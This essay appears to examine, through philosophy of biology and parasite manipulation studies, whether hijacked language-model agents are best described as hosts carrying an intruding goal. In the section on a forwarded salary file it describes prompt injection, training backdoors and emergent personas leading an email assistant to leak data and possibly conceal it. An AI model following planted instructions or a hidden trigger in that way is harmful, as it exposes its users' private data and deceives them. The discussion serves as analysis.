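# Whether a hijacked AI system is best predicted as a host with an intruding goal

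## Ascribing goals, and what a hijack does to the ascription

People often explain and predict what a system does by attributing a goal to it, or to some piece of its behaviour. They say that a swallow flies south to reach a warmer climate, or that an email assistant searches an inbox to find an invoice. Philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about whether such goal attributions report facts or only reflect a human habit of seeing purpose everywhere. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds cases of both, and argues that some attributions that are not literally true still help biologists see real patterns.

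It is harder to attribute a goal to a system when something else takes over part of its behaviour. Some parasites make an animal act in ways that serve the parasite and harm the animal, and the animal then no longer looks like one agent with one goal. Something similar can happen to AI systems that run on language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. A stranger can plant instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads. Training can leave a hidden trigger in a model, or bring out a character whose values differ from the usual ones. Here, a hijack is any process that makes a system act for an end other than the one it otherwise serves. Whether a hijacked AI system is easiest to predict as a host with an intruding goal depends on what it takes to attribute a goal to anything.

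### Goals as tools of prediction

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By default, the predictor assumes that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience.

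For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range. The *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies this to any such system, "whatever its innards".

That sounds far too generous, and Dennett illustrates the objection with a lectern. We could predict the lectern's behaviour perfectly by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit, so they add no predictive power. The same objection applies to proposing a second goal after a system has done something odd, since some goal will always fit an act that has already happened.

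A false belief needs what Dennett calls "a special genealogy", usually many true beliefs plus one bad input, such as an illusion or a fraud. A bizarre or self-damaging desire needs a special explanation too. So when a system acts against its usual goal, the intentional stance lets us revise the beliefs or the desires we ascribe to it, and much of the disagreement about hijacked models is about which revision predicts their behavior better. Dennett compares cases where neither revision works to a partly melted audio amplifier that no wiring diagram describes, and accepts that there may then be no fact of the matter about exactly what the system believes or wants.

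The method can also mislead where it seems to succeed. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which stalk prey by making detours around obstacles. Experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb, choosing their direction at each moment by whether horizontal lines are in view. They seem to plan their route because they appear to scan the terrain first and often have to let the prey out of sight. A biologist who credited them with foresight would presumably expect them to cope where the rule fails.

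### Two marks of goal-directed behaviour

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of a goal in how a system behaves and how its parts adjust to one another, and settled on plasticity and persistence. A plastic system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and a persistent one keeps to its goal despite disturbance. Lee and McShea (2020) illustrate both in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* with a homing torpedo. It finds the target ship whether it is launched from the south or the west, and if the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone. Suppes (2012) reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel used the knee-jerk reflex as an example of a controlled process that lacks persistence and so has no goal.

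Lee and McShea also devised a score for each mark. Their persistence score is how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal after being knocked off its path. Their plasticity score compares the length of the entity's path with that of a perfectly directed entity starting from the same distance. They tried both scores on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient. They concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. A system could therefore be good at finding new routes but poor at recovering from disturbance.

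Neither mark is proof of a goal. A marble in a bowl has no goal, yet it returns to the bottom from wherever one pushes it. People certainly have goals, yet they often drop them at the first difficulty. Okasha's main worry is that behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour. The same problem arises for AI agents. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything and can design the test environments, and the agent maximises its goal perfectly and generalises perfectly to new settings. No real agent meets the last two conditions.

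### When one goal fits the whole system

A trait such as a stag's antlers can have a function without having a goal. When a behaviour has both, they can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter with a lamp can show that they are tracking light, so their goal is steady light. The behaviour's function is the advantage that made it spread, which is probably something that goes along with light levels, such as avoiding predators.

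Functions belong to individual traits, whereas goals belong to the whole organism. Moving from functions to goals requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose, which means that the agent's goals fit together, or at least don't plainly conflict, and that its actions tend to further them. Small lapses don't matter, but when the lapses are large, it is no longer useful to talk about what the agent wants.

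Okasha's examples show each part failing. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy all sperm bearing a Y. This spreads the chromosome but leaves the fly with much less viable sperm, so one trait works against the fly's reproduction while most of the others serve it. An ant is in a similar position when a parasite drives it up a blade of grass, where a sheep may eat it. To show the second part failing, Okasha imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any pup without the gene. The gene could spread, and biologists could explain why, but the killing would defeat the mother's own goal of leaving surviving offspring.

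Wilson, reviewing Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that unity is rarely all or nothing. Some plants carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile, and Okasha treats sterility as a goal of those genes and not of the plant. Wilson asks why we could not equally say that the plant tolerates it. Human beings have many conflicting aims and still count as single agents. Wilson seems right that disunity alone seldom forces us to stop describing a system as one agent. But the objection does not show that the two descriptions predict equally well, which can be tested.

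### What there is inside a language-model agent

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Given some text, the model computes what is likely to come next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a language-model agent, a surrounding program runs the model in a loop. The program passes text to the model, carries out any tool call the model writes, such as a command to open a mailbox or send a message, and adds the result to the text for the next round.

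The model receives all its input as a single stream of text. Labels divide the stream into roles: system for the operator's standing instructions, user for the person's requests, and tool for content retrieved from sources such as web pages or mailboxes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the labels are also meant to carry authority. System text outranks user text, and the agent should use tool text as information without taking orders from it.

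As the model processes text, each of its layers produces patterns of numbers, called internal activity. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from that activity. Ye and colleagues built probes for role by wrapping identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the label. On a correctly labelled conversation about gardening, the probe for the model's own reasoning gave the reasoning passages an average score of 85% and the user's words 3%. When label and style conflicted, the probes mostly followed style, and classified text that sounded like a user as user text even under a tool label. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports more mixed results from an exploratory test that adapted role probes to detect planted instructions in newer Qwen and Gemma models. Scores ranged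 from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

It is an open question whether anything in this internal activity should be called a goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four small programming tasks. They found 122 attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier in the text, whose combined output encodes the next task. Using that output from three tokens before the code for a task began, they could produce a correct plain-language description of the task about 90% of the time. When they moved the encoding into a program in another language, the model usually wrote different code for the same operation, which is a kind of plasticity.

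However, the model keeps recomputing the goal from the task description in the prompt instead of storing it throughout. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from that description, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. They also note that models of the size they studied do not robustly keep to a goal against planted obstacles, so persistence in Nagel's sense was weak. If agents in general work like this, an agent's current goal lies partly in the text it reads, and anyone who can write into that text may be able to change the goal.

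### Four descriptions of one forwarded file

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. It writes a good summary but also forwards a salary file to a stranger. Any of three kinds of hijack could be the cause. The first is a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent reads as part of its work, perhaps one of the morning's emails. The second is a backdoor, a behaviour that training has put into the model and that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present, such as a phrase in a subject line. In the third, training has brought out a second persona, a stable, recognisable character with its own values and traits, and the model is acting under it.

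The simplest account, the single-agent description, gives the system one goal, or one set of goals, in all circumstances. For example, the assistant's goal may be to carry out whatever instructions it reads, which would explain both the summary and the forwarding. If so, a planted request for a harmless change to the summary should work as well as one for the salary file, and telling the assistant who wrote the request should make no difference.

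The deceived-agent description keeps the goal fixed and changes a belief. The assistant still aims to do what the user wants, but it has mistaken the stranger's line for the user's. This is a false belief of the kind Dennett describes, caused here by deception, and the finding that user-like text registers internally as user text gives the description some support. It predicts that the forwarding will stop once someone corrects the mistake. It also gives the assistant no reason to hide the forwarding, so the assistant might well mention it in the summary.

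The host-plus-intruder description involves two goals. The host is the system as it behaves when it isn't hijacked, with the goal that observers ascribe to it then. The intruding goal explains the hijacked behaviour and conflicts with the host's goal. Here the host's goal is to summarise email for its user, and the intruding goal is to get the file out. If this description is right, correcting the assistant's beliefs should not be enough to stop it, and it might conceal some of what it does.

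Finally, the forwarding may be an error or a fixed response that no goal helps to predict. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this possibility for backdoored models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They think a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is more likely to be producing a learned response than trying to make Alice believe anything. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it, that suggests habit.

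No single test separates all four. If the mail server rejects the stranger's address, a fixed response should fail or repeat itself uselessly, while an intruding goal should lead the assistant to try another channel. But a deceived assistant might also try another channel, since it thinks the user wants the file sent. Telling the assistant who wrote the instruction would separate a deceived assistant from one with an intruding goal, if it believes what it is told. Smith and colleagues explain why this is harder with models than with animals. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and can work out its beliefs from what it does. A model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain, its beliefs shift easily with context, and it may treat a description of a situation as an invitation to role-play.

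### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to an infected animal and to a hijacked model.

1. Does a second goal improve held-out prediction, that is, prediction of behaviour that the analyst did not use in fitting the description? This guards against the lectern's kind of goal, and formal measures can put a number on the gain.

2. Does the behaviour find another route when blocked? If it never does, the no-goal description is probably enough.

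3. Does the host's goal keep operating? An assistant that still writes accurate summaries while it leaks files gives an observer two patterns to predict. If the ordinary goal has vanished, one goal may simply have replaced another.

4. Does the second goal come from outside the host? A parasite has its own genes and a planted email has its own author, but a backdoor or a persona lies in the same weights as everything else the model does.

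5. Can anyone remove the second goal and leave the host intact? Deleting an email from the agent's text is easy. Training a behaviour out of the weights may change the host as well.

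## Ants with liver flukes and rodents with Toxoplasma

The lancet liver fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, is a small flatworm that breeds in the livers of sheep, deer and other grazing mammals. To get from one mammal to the next, it must pass through a snail and then an ant. A land snail eats the eggs, the larvae multiply inside it, and the snail sheds them in balls of slime, which ants eat. Most of the larvae settle in the ant's abdomen and form protective cysts, but one, or occasionally two or three, moves into its head. The larvae in the abdomen can become adults only if a grazing animal swallows the ant, which would normally be a rare accident. Infected ants make this more likely by climbing a plant, locking their jaws onto a leaf or petal, and hanging there.

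### Okasha's argument about the infected ant

According to Okasha, biologists who treat an animal as an agent assume that its traits serve smaller ends, such as finding food or keeping warm, which all contribute to one larger end, the animal's fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and leaving offspring). This assumption holds only if the genes behind the traits benefit from the same outcomes, in which case natural selection produces traits that complement one another. If the genes benefit from different outcomes, selection can produce traits that work against each other, even though each has its own function.

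The infected ant doesn't meet this condition, because its foraging serves its own survival and reproduction but its climbing serves the fluke. Okasha concludes that the ant behaves as if it were pursuing two incompatible goals at once, and that biologists who treat it as one fully unified agent "will not understand what they see". They would presumably look for some benefit to the ant in climbing, such as cooler air or fewer predators, and run the wrong experiments.

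The climbing ants are workers, which mostly help to raise the queen's offspring instead of their own. A worker can die for its nest, so harm to the ant is not enough to show that a behaviour serves something else. Quarantine, in which a sick worker leaves the nest and so might protect the others from infection, is an unlikely explanation for the climbing because infected ants return. Martín-Vega, Garbout and colleagues (2018), in *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface*, mention marked ants that let go of their flowers, went back to the nest and resumed ordinary work.

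Okasha calls the ant's condition a partial disunity of purpose, which is different from having no goal. Talking about the infected ant's goals is still useful, because most of its behavior fits the goal we would give a healthy ant, and the climbing follows a regular pattern of its own. An ant so ill that it stumbled about at random would be a better example of having no goal.

An organism can also be partly disunified without an invader. Okasha's verdict on the fruit fly whose X chromosome kills Y-bearing sperm is almost word for word the verdict on the ant, yet the genes responsible are the fly's own. The conflict arises because the X chromosome gains by getting into every offspring, while the rest of the genome loses the offspring that the Y-bearing sperm would have fathered.

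Many species have conflicts of this kind, but they have also evolved ways to suppress them. For example, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm normally gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on, and genes elsewhere in the genome benefit from suppressing a gene that skews those odds in its own favor. Okasha thinks this suppression is why we can usually treat an organism as one agent. An ant and a fluke have less reason to cooperate, because the ant's genes reach the next generation through its colony and the fluke's through a sheep. They do share one interest, since the flukes inside an ant die if it dies before a grazing animal eats it.

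### What makes the ant cling and let go

Fieldwork suggests that the climb depends more on temperature than on the hour, although Okasha describes it as happening every evening. Gasque and Fredensborg (2023), in *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, watched four anthills in a Danish forest on 13 days spread over a year. They counted the ants clinging to nearby plants at least six times a day, while a logger recorded the temperature and humidity. They observed 1,264 clinging ants and glued numbered tags to 172 of them to follow individuals. Dissections found the fluke in 97% of 174 ants collected from plants and in none of 80 collected from the nests, so clinging was a good sign of infection.

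Most ants clung early and late in the day, but time of day made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for temperature. Each extra degree Celsius lowered the odds of clinging by about 10%. On days with large temperature swings, tagged ants let go and reattached more often. In the cool weather of late September and early October, up to a third stayed attached all day. Of 30 tagged ants that were clinging one September evening, 29 were in the same place the next morning.

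Gasque and Fredensborg suggest that this sensitivity to temperature helps the fluke because deer tend to feed in the cooler hours and midday heat on an exposed stalk could kill the ant. As with a backdoor's trigger, the cue for the behaviour is different from the behaviour's purpose.

Martín-Vega and colleagues made X-ray scans of 18 ant heads from a site in Alberta, 12 of them infected, to find where the flukes were. Every ant taken from a flower had at least one larva without a cyst at the front of the suboesophageal ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells below the gullet. The nerve cells that control the fast jaw-closing muscles branch in the same place. In two heads that the team scanned more closely, a larva's sucker was touching the brain tissue. One of these heads held three larvae, and only the one furthest forward touched the brain.

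The larva is therefore well placed to affect the jaws. But its location alone can't explain the behaviour, because the ant seems to behave normally for long periods while the larva is still in its head. Martín-Vega and colleagues think the larva must do something more, perhaps changing its contact with the brain or releasing a chemical.

Li, Goater and Wasmuth (2026), in *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics*, tested whether a single chemical signal turns on when the ant attaches and off when it lets go. They compared infected and uninfected ants at four stages, from just before attachment to well after release, using 48 samples that each pooled six brains. The chemical differences between the two groups changed with the stage. While the ants were clinging, infected brains contained nearly three times as much adenosine as uninfected ones. Adenosine helps to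 regulate sleep in insects. In warmer conditions, when the ants were letting go, infected brains had 22% less serotonin and 16% less tyramine, two substances that researchers have linked to foraging and movement.

Li and colleagues point out that a clinging ant looks much like the bees and wasps that sleep on plants. They can't tell whether adenosine makes the ant cling or builds up because the ant is hanging still without food. If the fluke does work by setting off the ant's own sleep, then clinging is part of the ant's normal behaviour, and only its time and place serve the fluke. The ant's usual goals still wouldn't predict sleeping on the tip of a grass blade, but describing the ant as a host with an intruder wouldn't require anything like a second mind steering it.

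### Whose behaviour is it?

An organism's phenotype is the set of observable traits that its genes help to produce. The zoologist Richard Dawkins argued that it should also include the genes' effects outside the organism's body, which he called the extended phenotype. A beaver's genes affect its dam as well as its teeth, and natural selection can favour them for either effect. On this view, if some of the fluke's genes spread because they make ants cling, the clinging is part of the fluke's phenotype, even though the ant does it with its own jaws. According to Cloutier's (2013) review of *Host manipulation by parasites*, Dawkins describes a parasitised animal's phenotype as bent in a direction hostile to the animal's own genes.

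This gives biologists a principled way to decide whose behaviour it is, by working out whose genes spread because of it. To apply it fully, they would need to find the genes, and they have made more progress with some other parasites than with the fluke. Gasque and Fredensborg cite work showing that an enzyme encoded by baculoviruses helps make infected caterpillars hyperactive. They suggest that a similar enzyme could be involved in the fluke's case, but nobody has shown that it is.

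Biologists presume that the larva in the ant's head cannot infect the next host, whereas the larvae in the abdomen can, according to *Clonemate cotransmission supports a role for kin selection in a puppeteer parasite* (Criscione, van Paridon and colleagues, 2020). The larvae in the abdomen may be clones of the one in the head, in which case its genes can spread through them, much as a worker ant's genes spread through the queen's offspring. So if the clinging has a goal, the goal is not the survival of the larva that causes the clinging.

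A serious objection to calling it a goal is that what we have described so far is an evolutionary function, which neither the ant nor the fluke need represent as something to achieve. Okasha makes the point with worker honeybees, which eat eggs laid by other workers. Biologists may say that the bees want the queen's offspring raised instead, but a bee has no such desire and is only following its hormones. Talk of the bee's goal is shorthand for why the behaviour evolved, and does not describe what causes a bee to eat an egg. The same applies to saying that a fluke is "trying" to reach a sheep.

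Experiments can provide evidence of a represented goal. Okasha describes a test from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward that the experimenter then makes unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit. Piping plovers offer a more natural example. When a predator comes near their young, they pretend to have a broken wing and lead it away, adjusting the display to where the predator is and how it moves. Researchers have not reported anything like this in the clinging ant. The ant responds to temperature and would presumably cling as firmly in a field with no sheep.

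For Dennett, an attribution only has to predict well, so we could attribute a goal to an animal that doesn't represent one. But if we know only the function of a behaviour, we can predict what it will usually achieve in conditions like those in which it evolved. If the animal represents the goal, we can also expect it to adjust when conditions change or its usual method fails. The ant studies support the first kind of prediction, but they give us no reason to expect an infected ant to find another way to be eaten by a sheep after a farmer mows the field.

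### Are infected rodents attracted to cats?

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in the intestines of cats. It can live in other warm-blooded animals, including about a third of all people, and forms long-lasting cysts in the brain. Rats and mice normally avoid the smell of cats, even if they have never met one. According to a well-known claim, *Toxoplasma* turns this aversion into attraction, which delivers the parasite to cats.

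House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways*, studied how 36 male rats, half of them infected with Toxoplasma, responded to cat odor. Six weeks after infection, each rat spent 20 minutes near either a towel with bobcat urine or a female in heat behind a perforated divider. Infected rats spent more time exploring the urine than uninfected ones. The researchers then examined the rats' brains for a protein that marks recently active cells. In a region that responds to mates, cat urine produced about as much activity in infected rats as a female did in uninfected rats.

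House and colleagues concluded that the infection creates a kind of sexual attraction to the smell. This is close to a deceived-agent description, in which the rat still seeks mates and avoids predators but mistakes a predator's smell for a mate's. The mistake would be only partial, because a brain region involved in defence was also more active in the infected rats. House and colleagues therefore proposed that the attraction competes with fear.

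They also described the change as specific to cats, citing earlier studies in which infected rats kept their normal fear of other predators and behaved normally in anxiety tests. Their own experiment could not test this because it did not include any other predator's smell.

*Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues, 2020) compared how infected mice responded to bobcat urine and to other animals' smells. In the first experiment, male mice chose between a hiding place and an open compartment with bobcat urine, and the infected mice seemed clearly attracted to the urine. The second experiment used an arena with four compartments, containing the mouse's own bedding, guinea pig urine, fox urine and bobcat urine. Uninfected mice mostly stayed with their own smell. Infected mice left it more readily and spent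 more time exploring the guinea pig and fox smells, but showed no particular attraction to the bobcat urine.

Other tests pointed to a general loss of fear. Infected mice spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze and in a compartment with an anaesthetised rat. When an experimenter put a gloved hand in the cage, uninfected mice kept their distance or tried to bury it, while infected mice went up and touched it.

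Mice with more cysts in their brains usually behaved more abnormally. They also had more signs of inflammation, which correlated with the changes in behaviour. The cysts were scattered widely, in a different pattern in each mouse, and weren't concentrated in the regions that control fear. When Boillat and colleagues infected mice with altered parasites that produced fewer cysts, the mice behaved almost normally. Inflammation is a plausible cause, but these results don't prove it because inflammation and the number of cysts rose together.

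Boillat and colleagues say their findings refute the "myth" of a selective loss of cat fear. The evidence against a selective loss is good for mice but less decisive for rats, which may respond differently to infection. The two teams also used different parasite strains and very different doses. Still, the experiments show how easily an observer can read too precise a goal into a hijacked animal's behavior. If cat urine is the only strong smell available, an animal that wants to find a cat and an animal that has stopped being afraid will both approach it. An observer can tell them apart only when the animal has other smells to explore.

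Boillat and colleagues argue that a general change in behavior can still be adaptive for the parasite, even if it seems like a poor manipulation. A bold mouse is easier for a cat to catch. Other predators and scavengers may also eat it, and *Toxoplasma* can spread through them without sexual reproduction. The argument is reasonable, but the experiments did not measure whether cats catch more infected mice or whether the parasite spreads further.

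Boillat and colleagues also mention evidence against it. *Eimeria vermiformis*, a mouse gut parasite, makes mice less wary of predators too, though it never enters the brain and doesn't need a predator to complete its life cycle. So an infection can reduce a mouse's fear even when the parasite doesn't benefit from the mouse being eaten.

### Manipulation or side effect?

Other parasites present the same problem as *Toxoplasma*. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* lists three ways to interpret a change in an infected animal's behaviour. The change may be an adaptation that helps the parasite spread, it may benefit both parasite and host, or it may be a "boring by-product" of infection that benefits neither.

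Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, complain that most studies don't identify what the parasite released to change the host's brain or hormones. They show only that the animal is infected and that the change occurred, so they can't rule out the host's own immune response as the cause. Herbison and colleagues compare this to knowing that smoking raises dopamine in the brain without having heard of nicotine.

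They contrast this with the jewel wasp, which injects venom directly into a cockroach's brain. The venom interferes with particular nerve cells, so the cockroach no longer starts walking on its own, and the wasp leads it to a burrow. Here biologists know what the substance is, where the wasp stores it and what it does, so they can be confident that the wasp causes the change.

A host's behaviour can help a parasite even when the parasite doesn't specifically interfere with the host's brain. In *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites*, Hafer and Milinski (2015) used pairs of parasites with conflicting interests to investigate how a tapeworm makes sticklebacks take more risks. Their results suggested that the tapeworm simply drains the fish's energy, and a comparison of hungry and well-fed hosts supported this. A hungry fish that takes more risks to find food is still pursuing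 its usual goal, so the single-agent description fits it well.

Animals can sometimes show part of the behaviour associated with a parasite without being infected. Paper wasps infected with the insect *Xenos vesparum* abandon their nests and gather at sites where the parasite mates. *Zombies without puppeteers* (2026) describes an experiment that put sterile nylon threads into healthy workers to imitate the parasite's physical presence. These wasps tended to use less energy and were more likely to leave their nests. At least part of the infected wasps' behaviour may therefore be an ordinary response to having something lodged in the body, rather than manipulation by the parasite.

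The ant is a stronger case for manipulation than the mouse. Uninfected ants don't climb and cling like this, and general sickness would not obviously make an ant grip a petal when it is cool and let go when it is warm. Martín-Vega and colleagues also mention related flukes that settle in other parts of an ant's brain. These change the ant's behaviour in different ways, but still make the next host more likely to eat it. Researchers don't know what the larva releases, if anything.

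### The five questions applied to ants and mice

For the ant, a description that includes clinging clearly predicts held-out observations better than one that mentions only foraging and survival, but a simple rule about temperature, without a second goal, may account for much of the gain. Gasque and Fredensborg trained a statistical model on 70% of their observations, using temperature, date and other conditions but no goal, and it explained about half of the variation in the remaining 30%.

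The fluke's purpose may be more useful for predicting what happens in other species. Some parasites of gammarids, small freshwater and marine crustaceans, need to reach ducks. They make their hosts move towards the light, where ducks feed, and temperature has no effect on the behaviour. A biologist who knows which animal has to eat the host can therefore guess which cues are worth testing. But it is easy to rely too much on purpose as an explanation. About 70% of the ants on grass blades faced downwards, and Gasque and Fredensborg wonder if this keeps the larva in the ant's head shaded. It might, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the posture, and we could have found a purpose for the opposite posture too.

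Assuming that infected mice have the goal of reaching a cat makes their behavior harder to predict. That assumption wrongly implies that they prefer bobcat urine when offered several smells, and it doesn't explain why they approach a human hand. Reduced fear and greater curiosity explain both the lack of preference and the approach.

No one has properly tested whether infected ants or rodents find another route when the behaviour is blocked. When Li and colleagues prodded attached ants until they let go, the ants stayed on the plant for minutes or hours, then either clamped on again or left. This shows some persistence, but marked ants have returned to the same petal the next day, which looks more like a routine than a search for the best way to reach a deer. The mice in the four-compartment arena could go straight to the bobcat urine but didn't favour it.

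The host's goal still operates in the infected ant, but not while the ant is clinging. An attached ant doesn't feed or defend itself, and it returns to work after it lets go, so an observer can watch the two patterns separately. Infected mice don't show two such patterns. They could still tell a new object from a familiar one, so their short-term memory seemed intact, but they were bolder in many situations and no longer preferred the company of another mouse to an object. It seems simpler to describe one animal whose fears have changed than a normal mouse that a cat-seeking parasite takes over from time to time.

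Both parasites come from outside the host and have their own genes and their own route to the next generation, unlike the fruit fly's X chromosome. But the goal that an observer ascribes to the host's behaviour may not come from the parasite. For example, the infection might make a mouse bold only by triggering the mouse's own immune response.

These cases leave open whether the second goal can be removed while leaving the host intact. Warming an infected ant stops the clinging, but the larva stays in its head and the ant will cling again when it cools down. In rodents, House and colleagues cite a report that drugs which block dopamine receptors also block the attraction to cat urine, which suppresses the behaviour without removing the parasite. Even removing the parasite might not restore the animal. Boillat and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the changed behaviour depends on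 the cysts remaining in the brain.

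## Testing whether two goals predict behaviour better than one

In the mouse experiments, a wish to reach cats fitted the first test well and the second badly. To say how much better one description predicts than another, we need a score. Usually, each description is used to assign probabilities to the system's possible actions, and its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the system took. This score is called the log-likelihood and is measured in nats. A probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of 0.5 scores -0.69, and a probability of 0.02 scores -3.91. A vague description therefore loses a little on every action, while an overconfident one loses a lot when it is wrong. The scores are added across actions, and the description with the highest total has predicted best.

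### Scoring a single goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, used this kind of score to make Dennett's criterion exact. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the gain in log-likelihood from assuming that a system pursues a particular goal, compared with guessing at random among its options. They express the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

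A utility function doesn't tell us how an imperfect agent will act, because we also need to know how competent the agent is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the agent could achieve. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which is the behaviour with maximum entropy. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. They then keep the level that predicts best. For a utility function $U$ and a policy $\pi$, meaning the system's actual probabilities of choosing each action in each situation, the formula is:

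$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}\in\,\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm is the score of the prediction based on the goal, and the second is the score of a random guess. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over what the system actually does, and $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$ is the set of most-random behaviours, one or more for each level of success.

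Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and -1 for missing it. For a single choice like this, the most random behaviour at a given level of success takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how rational the agent is. The mouse's behaviour fits $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives the two actions weights of 2 and 0.5, and so probabilities of 80% and 20%. The average log-likelihood is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or -0.50. Random guessing scores -0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the goal would predict its behaviour perfectly and MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

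MEG is zero for a system that acts at random, and for any goal that the system can't affect. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change it, because $\beta$ halves to compensate. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MEG measures how unlikely the outcome is to be accidental, so an analyst must check separately whether the system is seeking or avoiding it.

Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent has that goal. In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that an agent had to reach in a grid. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score for that goal fell because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Likewise, if an email contains a hidden request for something the assistant would have done anyway, obedience is hardly any evidence of an intruding goal.

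### When the goal changes along the way

The formula above uses one utility function throughout. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) show in *Agents and Devices* how misleading that can be. They moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons, first towards the magenta one and then, before it arrived, towards the green one. Describing this path took 92.1 nats with a model of an agent that has a single fixed goal, 64.5 with a device that reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, and 30.3 with an agent that can switch goals, where fewer nats mean a better description.

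An analyst who compared only the first two descriptions would have concluded that the triangle had no goal. Similarly, a hijacked system can look aimless to someone who assumes it can have only one goal. The switching description is more flexible, but it gives each switch a low probability, which falls as the path gets longer, so it predicts well only if switches are rare.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, developed a method, PRISM, that infers switching goals from recordings of behaviour. The researcher chooses how many goals to look for but doesn't say what they are or when they change. PRISM starts with rough guesses and then alternates between two steps. It estimates which goal each move served, then uses those estimates to improve its account of each goal and to train a small neural network that works out the current goal from the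 history. This equation gives the estimate for each move:

$$w_k=\frac{g_k\,p_k}{g_1p_1+g_2p_2+\cdots+g_Kp_K}$$

Here $w_k$ is the probability that the move served goal $k$, $g_k$ is the weight the network gives that goal based on the history, and $p_k$ is the probability that an agent with that goal would make the observed move from where it was. Dividing by the total for all $K$ goals makes the $w_k$ add up to 1.

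Suppose the network gives weights of 0.5 to finding water, 0.3 to going home and 0.2 to exploring. The mouse then turns left, which has a probability of 0.8 if it is seeking water, 0.1 if it is going home and 0.25 if it is exploring. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.40, 0.03 and 0.05, and dividing 0.40 by their sum gives an 83% chance that the mouse was seeking water.

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose goals they knew. Each time the agent hit a barrier, it became more likely to give up on its destination, and PRISM's estimate of its goal changed sharply after repeated collisions. They then used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. A port at the end of one passage supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. With three goals, PRISM separated the mice's moves into seeking water, going home and exploring.

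On recordings not used for fitting, PRISM with three goals had an average log-likelihood of -0.65 per move. The best rival, SWIRL, which also allows several goals, scored -0.73. PRISM with only one goal scored -0.87. Roughly, the three-goal version gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL and 42% for the one-goal version.

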